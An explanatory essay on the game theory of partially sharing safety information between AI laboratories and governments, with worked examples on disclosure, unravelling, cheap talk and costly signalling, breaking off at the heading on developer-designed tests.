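# Partial sharing of safety information between governments and laboratories whose interests only partly agree

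## What the parties know, and what sharing it costs them

Partial sharing of safety information means telling another party some of what one knows about a danger and withholding the rest. Governments do it with intelligence, software firms with security flaws, nuclear operators with accident reports, and AI laboratories with the results of tests on their models. The sender is the party that holds the information, and the recipient is the party that may receive it. Their interests are often only partly aligned, meaning that each benefits from some of the other's gains and loses from others. For example, two manufacturers compete for the same customers, but both may suffer if one's product kills someone and the public turns away from the whole industry.

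In *Sharing and Using Intelligence in International Organizations* (2000), Helene Boatner, a former American intelligence officer who spent two years supporting the US Mission to the United Nations, described a contradiction in sharing intelligence. Intelligence is most valuable, in the abstract, when only one party has it, she wrote, but it is useful only once it reaches someone who can act on it.

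### Safety-relevant information and its sources

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a computer security handbook from the US standards institute NIST, defines threat information as anything related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect the people behind the threat. The definition also works for other fields if it is extended to cover accidents as well as attacks.

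An accident report is the most familiar case. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*, the institute collects problems from one plant, along with solutions that worked, and passes them to the owners of others. A discovered flaw, such as a hole in a widely used program, is the same sort of information about harm that has not happened yet. So is a test result, since a firm that finds its safety filter failing on a certain kind of request has learned where every firm with a similar filter should look. Intelligence about a third party's violation differs because the danger comes from someone outside the exchange. In the 1990s the United States, Britain and Israel gave intelligence to UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for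 ridding Iraq of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Each piece of safety information comes from a person, device, method or dataset. Readers can sometimes identify that source from the information itself, and this risk causes much of the reluctance to share.

### The sender's choices

A sender can release information in full, in part, or not at all. The United States gave UN peacekeeping planners what Boatner describes as a stream of intelligence-based information that the agencies had first sanitised by removing details that pointed to the source. The most limited form of partial release is the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces the recipient that one statement is true and reveals nothing else.

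Or the sender can choose who receives the information. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the general insights of risk models widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also thought a model's structure was often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well in new settings. If the sender trusts no recipient with the raw material, it may use a confidential intermediary, which pools sensitive information or acts on it without passing it on.

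The sender can delay release, for instance until the maker of a program has repaired a flaw. Delay works badly for information that quickly loses its value. Boatner notes that much of the tactical information in a peacekeeping operation is valuable for only hours or days. Finally, the sender can attach a condition. The most common condition in intelligence is originator control, which bars a recipient from passing information on without the permission of the party that supplied it.

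### What the sender gains

The sender gains most directly when the recipient avoids a harm that would also have reached the sender. Johnson and colleagues describe this effect in computer networks, where an organisation that closes a security hole after a warning leaves attackers fewer routes, which gives some protection even to organisations that ignored the warning. Between states, the shared harm may be a terrorist attack or the spread of a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*, a 2019 briefing for Congress, records that the United States has occasionally shared intelligence even with adversaries when they shared a narrow interest, though it calls such exchanges the exception.

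A sender may also want something back. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) models private information as an asset that players trade for other private information, at a cost to each. The return can also be something other than information. According to a CIA review of his book, the political scientist James Walsh sees intelligence as a commodity. States trade it because both sides benefit, or because they want something else in return, such as aid or a promise of protection. Walsh mentions in *Intelligence Sharing*, an LSE interview, that countries whose interests are less aligned have shared intelligence in many cases, so trust cannot be the only thing that supports the practice. The prospect of a return would help to explain why these countries share.

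Reputation is harder to count as a gain, because sharing can improve or damage it. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), a game-theoretic model of firms that report security information to one another, acknowledges that openness may win the trust of partners and customers, but it also lists lost reputation, lost business and a falling share price among the costs of admitting a breach.

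### What the sender loses

Exposure cost is what the sender loses because the disclosure reveals a source, a method, a weakness or a commercial secret. Intelligence services usually worry most about the source. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations of international rules but hold back for fear of exposing how they found out. Firms face a milder version of this problem. Johnson and colleagues warn that a security log shows what a firm's defences can detect, so an attacker who sees it can change targets or methods. Sometimes the relationship itself is secret. An essay from CSIS (2025), a Washington research institute, says one obstacle to American intelligence sharing is the political damage partners suffer when their ties to US services become public.

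Sharing can also reduce the sender's lead. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls the general risk a competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor grows stronger by obtaining information and so weakens one's own position, even if it means no harm. How much a laboratory loses this way depends partly on whether it publishes alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories racing for one prize under a common danger. When all of them publish their capability findings (the results that make systems more powerful) at once, each contribution moves every laboratory forward together, their relative positions don't change, and each of the N laboratories wins with probability 1/N. This case is idealised, and the paper treats publishing safety findings as a separate policy with different effects. In practice, the two are hard to separate. *In Which Areas of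 Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists advancing dangerous capabilities and exposing strategic technology among the risks that rival states might see in joint safety work.

Sharing safety information also carries legal risk, because a document that describes a danger can later show a court that its author knew of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, describes organisations suppressing the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. The workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried about anyone who discloses a risk before a remedy exists, and suggested legal protections for those who report, known as safe harbours. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists antitrust law and existing contracts as further legal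 obstacles.

The last loss usually listed is the harm from information hazards. It falls mostly on people other than the sender, so a sender that considers only its own interests will give it too little weight. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. Cutting the data from a report deals with the first risk but may leave the second in place.

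Sharing information can also hurt the sender if the recipient treats it as a substitute for its own spending on security. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* points out that a firm benefits from its neighbours' investments, so it has another reason not to disclose information if doing so leads them to invest less.

### Private information, beliefs and equilibrium

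In game theory, a player has private information when it knows something relevant to the outcome that the other players do not. Theorists call this information the player's type. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), for example, a type consists of a player's ethics (good or bad), skill and motivation. The rules of the game, by contrast, are common knowledge, which means that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

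Players start with beliefs about one another's types and revise them as they observe what the others do. Suppose laboratory B puts the chance that its system contains a certain flaw at 10%. It thinks laboratory A would send a warning in 80% of the cases where the flaw exists, and in 5% of the cases where it does not, through error or a wish to slow B down. If a warning arrives, Bayes' rule raises B's estimate to

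$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 64\%.$$

If no warning arrives, B's estimate falls to about 2%. If B instead believes A is a less scrupulous rival that would send a false warning 40% of the time, the same warning raises the estimate only to 18%, because B has a different opinion of who sends such warnings and why. B's interpretation of silence also depends on this kind of judgement. When B knows that A holds checkable evidence, B may read silence as bad news, and this pressure can lead nearly all senders to disclose, a process called unravelling.

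An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player expects to do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) sets out a stricter version for sequential games, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each player must act in its own best interest at every stage, given what it then believes, and its beliefs must be consistent with the players' strategies.

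An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the 2016 model of firms that share security information, no firm discloses anything if the game lasts a single round. This follows almost directly from the assumption that a firm loses more by disclosing than it gains itself. Calculating the loss and the gain shows whether that assumption holds in a given case.

### Two laboratories and one flaw

Laboratory A knows of a flaw that gives laboratory B a 20% chance of an accident. In an accident, B would lose 100 units and A would lose 30, because regulators and customers would punish both. The alignment weight, λ, is the share of the recipient's loss that also falls on the sender. Here A is the sender and B the recipient, so λ is 0.3.

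If A shares a full report, the chance of an accident falls from 20% to 5%, but A loses 8 by exposing its methods and commercial secrets. If A shares a sanitised report, the chance falls to 10% and A loses 2. If A stays silent, it loses nothing up front, but the chance stays at 20%. A would lose 30 in an accident, so its expected loss from staying silent is 20% of 30, or 6.

| A's choice | Chance of accident | A's expected loss from it | Exposure cost | A's net gain over silence | B's gain | Joint gain |
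|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 20% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanitised report | 10% | 3 | 2 | +1 | 10 | 11 |
| Full report | 5% | 1.5 | 8 | −3.5 | 15 | 11.5 |

A sends the sanitised report. The full report would be best for the two laboratories together, but only by 0.5. Nearly all the joint gain comes from A sharing anything at all.

The joint figures treat A's exposure cost as a loss that benefits nobody. If the 8 were instead business that passed from A to B, the two would together gain 19.5 from the full report and 13 from the sanitised one. Holding back the detail would then waste much more of the joint gain.

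With λ left open, A's net gain from a report that lowers the chance of an accident to $p$ at exposure cost $c$ is

$$100\lambda(0.20 - p) - c.$$

The sanitised report is worth 10λ − 2 to A, which is positive only if λ exceeds 0.2. Below that, A says nothing. The full report is worth 15λ − 8, which is better than silence once λ passes about 0.53. But by then A would already share the sanitised report, and the full report is better than that only if λ exceeds 1.2, which means the accident would have to hurt A more than it hurt B. Closer alignment alone will therefore not lead A to share the full report in any ordinary case. At λ = 0.3, the full report is worth −3.5 to A and the sanitised one +1, so A prefers the full report only if it brings a further return above 4.5 that the sanitised report would not also bring. B could in principle compensate A, but the full report is worth only 5 more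 to B than the sanitised one, which leaves little room for a bargain.

It is difficult to say what λ is in real industries, but share prices give some idea of its sign. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, tested whether passengers switch to rivals after a crash or fly less. They compared movements in the shares of other airlines with how far each one's market overlapped with that of the airline that had crashed, and found support for both effects. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rival airlines' shares fell after large disasters and rose after accidents with few deaths. Among manufacturers, the gain from customers switching can outweigh any fall in demand. Martins, Cró and Moutinho studied eight Boeing incidents from the first half of 2024 and found that Boeing's shares fell while those of Airbus and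 Embraer rose.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they are a rough guide to what a laboratory or an airline would lose from an accident. If the sender would profit from a rival's accident, λ is negative, and a sender that considers only its own interests will stay silent even when giving a warning has no direct downside. Based on the airline evidence, rivals are more likely to profit from small accidents than from disasters.

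### What the example leaves out

The table assumes that B believes A. Suppose B acts on the sanitised report only with probability q, while A loses 2 either way. A's expected gain is then 3q − 2, so A sends the report only if q is above two-thirds. But the cuts that protect A also make the report less convincing. Boatner observed that international organisations are unlikely to accept conclusions without the evidence behind them, particularly when the conclusions favour one side of a dispute. At UNSCOM, governments would not discuss their sources, and confidence in the intelligence fell when inspectors failed to find the suspected materials. Johnson and colleagues note that anonymity has a similar drawback, since recipients may trust an unknown source less and cannot tell whether two reports come from independent sources. Jensen modelled countries that share intelligence on terrorism and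 found that full sharing can be an equilibrium when the information is verifiable, meaning that a sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. Full sharing cannot be an equilibrium when countries have only cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check.

B may also suspect the flaw already. If its own precautions have cut the chance of an accident to 12%, a sanitised report that lowers it to 10% benefits A by only 0.6, less than the 2 A loses by sharing it, so A does better to keep quiet. A may have no way of knowing this, because only B knows what precautions it has taken.

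The example also ends after one move. If the two laboratories expect to deal with each other again, later warnings from B could make up the missing 4.5, provided A has some reason to think B will send them.

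## Evidence that can be checked: what silence reveals

In the example of the two laboratories, B could not tell what A's silence meant. But if B knows that A holds verifiable information, then under ideal conditions B can infer from A's silence that the information is as bad as it could be.

### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a monopolist who knows the quality of its product and will never deal with the same buyers again. He chose this case because it gives a seller the most reason to mislead. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie. Suppose it sells apples in a box that holds up to 100. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing seven. If there is no label, they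 conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman, whose customers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable.

The argument also applies to safety records. Suppose each sender has a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. The recipient rewards each sender with business or lighter supervision, in proportion to the score it expects that sender to have.

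Suppose that at first nobody discloses. The average score is 0.5, so receivers credit a silent sender with 0.5, and every sender with a higher score does better by proving it. Once those senders have disclosed, the silent ones average only 0.25. Senders between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the average among the silent to 0.125. Each further round halves the average again, and only a sender with a score of exactly 0 never gains by disclosing. In equilibrium, these rounds don't have to take place, because everyone can work out the result in advance.

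Grossman concluded that if fraud is illegal and proof is free, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing, since sellers will disclose anyway. He also considered qualities that are too costly to describe or check, such as how well a car is built. Buyers can still see whether the car breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can replace a statement about quality, and a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals doubts about the car. An operator that accepts full liability for accidents would be making a similar statement about its safety.

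### Disclosure that costs something

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, which stops the unravelling part of the way down. Call the cost *c*, and let *t* be the score at which a sender is indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet. Disclosure earns that sender *t* − *c*. The scores of the silent senders run evenly from 0 to *t*, so silence earns *t*/2. Setting the two equal gives

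$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 2c.$$

With *c* = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.2. Senders below 0.2 stay silent, and the recipient correctly takes them to average 0.1.

Senders as a group lose from this arrangement. The recipient's estimates are right on average, so the average reward is 0.5 however many senders disclose. But disclosing takes 0.1 from each of the 80% who do it, so senders end up with 0.08 less on average than if all had kept quiet. Those who disclose do so because the recipient would otherwise give them a lower estimate.

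Here *c* is the exposure cost described earlier, and it varies a great deal between fields. A restaurant loses almost nothing by putting a hygiene certificate in the window. An intelligence service that would lose an agent by showing its evidence may face a *c* above 0.5, and at that level even a sender with a perfect score stays silent. A recipient who understands this will learn nothing from the service's silence. The same reasoning affects partial reports. Grossman's buyers take a vague label at its lowest possible value because the seller could have been precise without losing anything. When precision would expose a source, the recipient can't easily tell whether the sender removed details to protect someone or because they were unfavourable.

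### Senders who may have no evidence

Unravelling also stops if the recipient is unsure whether the sender has any evidence. In the standard model, from Dye (1985), the sender has evidence of its score with probability *p*. Otherwise it has none and cannot prove that it has none. The model again assumes that disclosure itself does not reduce the sender's payoff.

Silent senders are now a mixture. Those without evidence average 0.5. Those with evidence that scores below the cut-off *t* average *t*/2, and they make up a share *pt* of all senders. A sender exactly at the cut-off earns *t* by disclosing, and this must equal the average score of the silent:

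$$t = \frac{(1-p)\tfrac{1}{2} + pt\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + pt}.$$

Multiplying out gives $pt^2 + 2(1-p)t - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

| Chance that a sender has evidence | Cut-off for disclosure | Share of silent senders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Even slight doubt about whether a sender has evidence can hide a surprising number of bad records. When 99% of senders have evidence, those scoring below 0.09 can stay silent and be mistaken for the 1% who have none. The doubt also hurts senders who have nothing to hide. When half of all senders have evidence, a sender without any is rated 0.41, although its expected score is 0.5.

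*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern across a family of later models. Unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it lacks any. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former American attorney general whose motives as a witness were still unclear some ten years later. His listeners were unsure of the facts and of how much he knew about them, and the second uncertainty is enough to stop the unravelling.

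### Why rivals fall short of full disclosure

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) asked when competitors reveal all their private information before they act. Their main conditions are that each player can prove what it knows, and that each player always gains when the others' beliefs move in one direction. Others can then treat silence as the worst case, because they know what a silent player would most want to hide. For example, a manufacturer that competes on volume wants its rivals to think its costs are low, so that they cut their own output. Manufacturers with low costs therefore show their accounts, and rivals assume that a manufacturer who shows nothing has high costs.

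Rivals with safety information often cannot prove what they know. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that evidence is usually a noisy sign of the truth, so a sender can know more than any document would establish. After months of working with its system, a laboratory may be confident that the system is safe but have only a few test results to show for it. The recipient must also be able to understand the proof. Grossman set aside cases where the recipient cannot, such as a patient who would need four years of medical school to judge a doctor's work on ulcers. A rival laboratory has the training, but it may need access to the system itself, which the sender most wants to keep private.

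The condition about beliefs is also doubtful. A laboratory wants customers and regulators to think its methods are safe, but it may want a rival to think the same methods are dangerous, so that the rival slows down. If the laboratory publishes nothing, the rival cannot tell whether it is hiding evidence of danger or of safety, so the rival has no single worst case to assume.

Rivals seldom know which tests the others have run, so Dye's problem would remain even if both conditions held. It is probably the most serious of the three obstacles, because a sender can create this doubt merely by not announcing its tests.

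### Do recipients treat silence as bad news?

All of these models assume that recipients reason correctly about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender privately learns a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or leaves a blank. The recipient then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the recipient earns more when it is closer to the truth. In theory, all senders reveal their number, except perhaps those with a 1, so recipients take a blank to mean 1.

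The senders in the experiment revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Their beliefs about how recipients would react were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs. Many recipients were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses.

Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, repeated the version without feedback at the University of Nottingham with 303 participants, who played 30 rounds each. They matched each sender with two recipients instead of one and paid participants for stating accurate beliefs. In one treatment, the two recipients could discuss the round by chat for up to a minute. In another, the instructions described the number as a restaurant's hygiene rating. The shares of senders who revealed their number were as follows.

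| Number held | Basic game | With discussion | With restaurant setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| 3 | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | 90% | 87% | 95% |

In the basic game, the withheld numbers averaged 1.96, and recipients guessed 2.26 on average. Someone who drew no conclusion from a blank would have guessed 3, so recipients treated silence as bad news but made only about 70% of the correction they should have. Their stated beliefs show that they judged holders of low numbers accurately but went wrong by underestimating how often holders of high numbers reveal them.

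Neither discussion nor the restaurant setting made a significant difference to the guesses. Only about 3% of the chat messages contained reasoning about why a sender would stay silent, but pairs who sent more of these messages tended to guess lower.

The recipients' optimism explains only part of the silence. A sender holding a 2 was right to hide it, since recipients guessed 2.26 when they saw a blank. But more than a third of senders holding a 3 also left a blank, which lost them money. Montero and Sheth estimate that senders were further from their best strategy than recipients were.

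Farina and colleagues ran a different game with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Senders saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew lettered balls from it, and recipients judged the colour from the balls that the senders chose to show. When senders had one ball and could show it, they did so 66% of the time, while the predicted rate was at least 78%. Recipients were again too optimistic, even though they learned the truth after every round and the analysis covers only the last 15 of 30 rounds, so feedback does not always correct this error. When senders could pick a few balls from a large number, they rarely hid anything outright, and their choice of which balls to show distorted the evidence more than concealment did.

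A few credulous recipients are enough to keep poor records hidden. In the earlier example, with scores between 0 and 1 and no disclosure cost, if one recipient in five takes silence to mean the average of 0.5 and the others reason correctly, the cut-off below which scores are withheld solves *t* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *t*/2, which gives about 0.17. A disclosure cost of 0.08 would have roughly the same effect.

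Students playing for a few pounds may be poor stand-ins for regulators or rival engineers, who have more at stake and more experience. But Montero and Sheth also compare their results with evidence from a real market, a study of salad dressings by Mathios (2000). Makers nearly always disclosed a low fat content, but disclosed a medium one about 60% of the time and a high one about 9% of the time. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* also notes that senders in many settings hold information about several attributes at once. A missing figure is harder to interpret when a product reports five other good ones than when a game involves only a single number.

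Restaurants in England may choose whether to display their official hygiene rating. A 2019 survey that Montero and Sheth cite provides evidence of how people interpret a missing one. Of the respondents, 62% associated it with poor hygiene. Another 17% thought the business had not been inspected, which is how Dye's recipients reason, and 9% thought the owner had not got round to putting up the sticker.

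### The incentive not to look

So far, each sender has obtained evidence by chance, but in practice a sender usually decides whether to run a test. Shavell (1994) examined this decision for sellers. A seller that may withhold bad results has a strong incentive to test, because it can still advertise good ones. A duty to disclose removes that advantage, and the seller may then choose not to test.

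Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, that testing reduces a sender's payoff by *k*, and that a sender who tests must disclose the result. An untested sender earns the average score, 0.5, while a tested sender earns its true score minus *k*, which averages 0.5 − *k*. Nobody tests, because testing lowers the expected payoff.

If the duty is removed and senders can test in secret, a silent sender earns 0.5 when recipients expect no testing. A sender that tests anyway has an even chance of scoring above 0.5, in which case it discloses the score and earns 0.75 on average. Otherwise it stays silent and still earns 0.5. Its expected earnings are 0.625, so it gains by testing whenever *k* is below 0.125. As recipients come to expect tests, silent senders earn less and the gain from testing rises, reaching 0.5 when recipients expect every sender to test. When *k* is between 0.125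 and 0.5, whether senders test depends on what recipients expect.

This result depends on secret testing as much as on the freedom to stay silent. If recipients can see that a sender has run a test, they take its silence as a sign of a bad result, so the sender ends up disclosing as though the law required it. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) reports that Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that disclosure rules never change the possible outcomes when senders gather evidence openly and can prove what they find. Henry (2009) compared open with secret research and found that secrecy may lead a sender to do more research, to counter the suspicion that it is disclosing selectively.

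Besides protecting its reputation, a sender may test to find flaws it can repair. It will do so even under a duty to disclose if the repair is worth more to it than *k*. But the sender counts only its own share of the harm a repair would prevent, and it may worry that a bad result will later be used as evidence of negligence. Suppose a test costs the sender 0.05 and reduces its accident losses by 0.02 and other people's by 0.20. Under a duty to disclose, the sender skips the test, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost by 0.17.

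Requiring the sender to test as well as disclose solves this problem when the test's benefit to everyone exceeds its cost and an outsider can check that the sender ran it properly. It also removes Dye's problem, because the recipient then knows that the evidence exists. A law that made AI developers report their results but let them choose whether to test would solve neither problem.

The duty works less well if the sender controls how the test is done. In the model in *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), a sender that gathers evidence in secret and can prove good news never acquires better news than its message requires. A certificate for scores of at least 0.7 would then indicate a score of exactly 0.7, as with Grossman's label on the box of apples. Compulsory disclosure can also remove information that silence would have carried. Farina and colleagues found that a minority of senders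 withheld favourable evidence when they knew it would mislead. Partly for this reason, a disclosure mandate had mixed effects in simulations based on their data.

The hygiene scheme avoids most of these difficulties in Wales and Northern Ireland, where the law requires businesses to display the rating. A restaurant there can't hide its rating from customers, and it can't choose the test because a public authority issues the rating.

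## Claims that cannot be checked, and tests chosen by the sender

So far we have assumed that the sender can hide evidence but not fake it. Many warnings come with no evidence, because showing it would expose a source or because none exists yet. The recipient then has only the sender's word, and how much it can learn from that depends on how far their interests differ.

### How much a bare claim can convey

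*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. In the usual worked example, applied here to a safety flaw, the sender knows how dangerous the flaw is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sends a free message that nobody can check, and the recipient decides how much precaution to take. The recipient wants precaution to equal danger. The sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias *b*, perhaps because it would share in the harm but does not pay for the precautions. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the precaution taken and the level it wanted, and both know *b*.

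The recipient can't rely on exact figures in this game. If it took them at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.05 that saw a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45. The recipient would learn to subtract 0.05, the sender would then add 0.10, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

Ranges can survive, because they rule out small exaggerations. A sender near the top of one range can only jump to the next, and the recipient may then do more than even the sender wants. On hearing a range, the recipient chooses its midpoint. At a cut-off between two ranges, the sender must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its preferred action must lie exactly halfway between them. This makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest of *N* ranges has width *w*, the widths add up to

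$$Nw + 2N(N-1)b = 1.$$

Since *w* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. With *b* = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the sender can use at most three. The lowest range then has a width of 0.4/3, or about 0.13, and the cut-offs are at 0.13 and 0.47.

| Bias *b* | Most ranges | Cut-offs | Reduction in the recipient's expected loss |
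|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

When *b* is 0.25 or more, the only range left is the whole scale, so the message conveys nothing. Imprecision hurts the sender too. Even at *b* = 0.05, its expected loss is about seven times what it would be if it could commit to reporting the exact figure.

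The table gives the best case. However close the two parties' interests are, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender chooses messages at random and the recipient ignores the messages. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges before the sender learns the state.

### Alarm levels and vague warnings

With a bias of 0.05, an alarm system can have only three useful levels. A scale with ten would convey no more, because the sender would use the extra levels to exaggerate and the recipient would learn to treat several of them as one. The highest level is the vaguest, since it covers every danger above 0.47. A recipient who hears it takes precautions of 0.73, which is too much for a danger of 0.5 and too little for a danger of 1. A warning can therefore be vague even when the sender knows exactly how large the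 danger is. Pressing the sender for a figure won't help unless the sender can also show some evidence.

The pattern reverses when the sender wants less precaution than the recipient, as a firm might when it describes its own product. Dean (2017) works through this case in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University. With the same bias of 0.05, the cut-offs move to 0.53 and 0.87. The firm's assurance that the danger is low now covers more than half the scale, while its admission that the danger is severe covers only the top 0.13 of the scale. A recipient can take the admission quite literally but should treat the assurance as weak evidence.

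A sender may also know less than it could. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) models a sender that decides what to find out, when finding out more takes resources. The sender has no reason to gather detail that it would not pass on. A recipient does not always learn more by gathering its own information, either. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that the recipient's own information can make the sender's ranges less informative. One reason may be that exaggeration is less risky for the sender when the recipient can partly correct for it.

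Talk helps much more when the parties mainly need to coordinate. In an example from Dean's notes, a hunt succeeds only if every villager joins, and each villager privately knows how burdensome joining would be. Without talk, nobody hunts. If each villager first says whether they will join, they can hunt whenever everyone says yes, and nobody gains by lying. Laboratories would be in a similar position if they were considering a precaution that works only when all of them adopt it. But a laboratory that benefited when its rivals adopted the precaution in vain would have a reason to say yes and then not adopt it.

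### Two audiences

A warning often reaches people other than its intended recipient. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender that knows which of two states holds and speaks to two audiences, each of which then chooses between two actions. An audience can believe what the sender tells it in private if the sender would not gain by lying to it in either state. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, so the sender considers its total payoff from both.

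The laboratory in the earlier example wants customers to think its method is safe and a rival to think it is dangerous. The figures below show how much it gains by telling the truth instead of claiming the opposite.

| Audience | If the method is safe | If the method is dangerous | Is the claim credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers alone | +5 | −3 | No |
| Rival alone | −2 | +4 | No |
| Both, in public | +3 | +1 | Yes |

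In private, the laboratory would tell customers that any method is safe and tell its rival that any method is dangerous, and both know this. In public, these temptations oppose each other, and in this case honesty is the better choice whether the method is safe or dangerous. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants its bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

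A claim that would be credible in private can also stop being credible when a second audience hears it. Suppose a government gains 2 by telling a partner state the truth about a threat, whether or not the threat is serious. At home it wants to sound alarmed, and it would lose 5 by admitting that there is no serious threat. If it made that admission in public, it would be 3 worse off than if it lied, so the partner can't rely on its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that public treaty talks could turn into empty posturing for this reason, and that a reference letter may be less honest if its subject will read it.

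In their model, a sender that would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public. McLean (2008) found in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* that this can fail with three possible states instead of two. A sender may also prefer to say nothing even when a public statement would be believed. For example, a government plans to build a road through one of two neighbourhoods. If it keeps quiet, residents of both may keep investing in their homes, while an honest announcement would stop investment in one.

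*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first. A recipient of a public warning therefore needs to know who else the sender wanted to influence.

### Paying to be believed

A sender can make a warning believable by giving up something valuable when it sends it. In the two-laboratory example, A saves 4.5 if B acts on a true warning, reducing B's own chance of an accident from 20% to 5%. Suppose a false warning would be worth 2 to A, because B would waste time looking for a nonexistent flaw. If A loses nothing by sending a warning, it sends one whether or not the flaw is real, and B learns nothing. But if A suspends sales of its own product for a week when it sends the warning, at a cost of 3, it gains 1.5 when the flaw is real and loses 1 when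 it is not. B can then believe the warning, even though the suspension gives no details of the flaw.

Any sacrifice between 2 and 4.5 would work. A larger one would stop A from giving a warning even when the flaw was real. If a false warning were worth more than 4.5 to A, no sacrifice of this kind would work, because one large enough to stop a false warning would also stop a true one.

A penalty for lying is less of a burden, since honest senders don't incur it. Kartik models this in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, where the penalty grows as the report gets further from the truth. Such a penalty is hard to apply to warnings, because if B takes precautions and no accident follows, nobody may ever learn whether the flaw was dangerous.

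Exposing a source can persuade a recipient by providing evidence that the recipient can check. It also shows that the sender would rather lose the source than have the warning ignored, which can persuade even a recipient that cannot check what the source said. If the source is worth 8 to the sender, the recipient can infer that the sender expects to save at least 8. A sanitised report leaves out detail and is also a weaker signal, because the sender gives up much less by sharing it.

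Exposing a source makes a warning credible only if the recipient knows what the sender has lost. A sender with no source loses nothing by inventing one, so the recipient must at least be able to tell that the source is real. A real source may also be less valuable than it seems, as when an intelligence service exposes an agent it expects to lose next month anyway. Because the sender loses the source even when the recipient believes the warning, a service will use this signal only for dangers that are serious to the service itself.

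Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983) describe a commercial version of this sacrifice. An innovating firm persuades investors by revealing part of what it knows, although its rivals can read the disclosure too. Farrell and Gibbons cite the paper as a case of costly signalling to two audiences.

### When the developer designs the test

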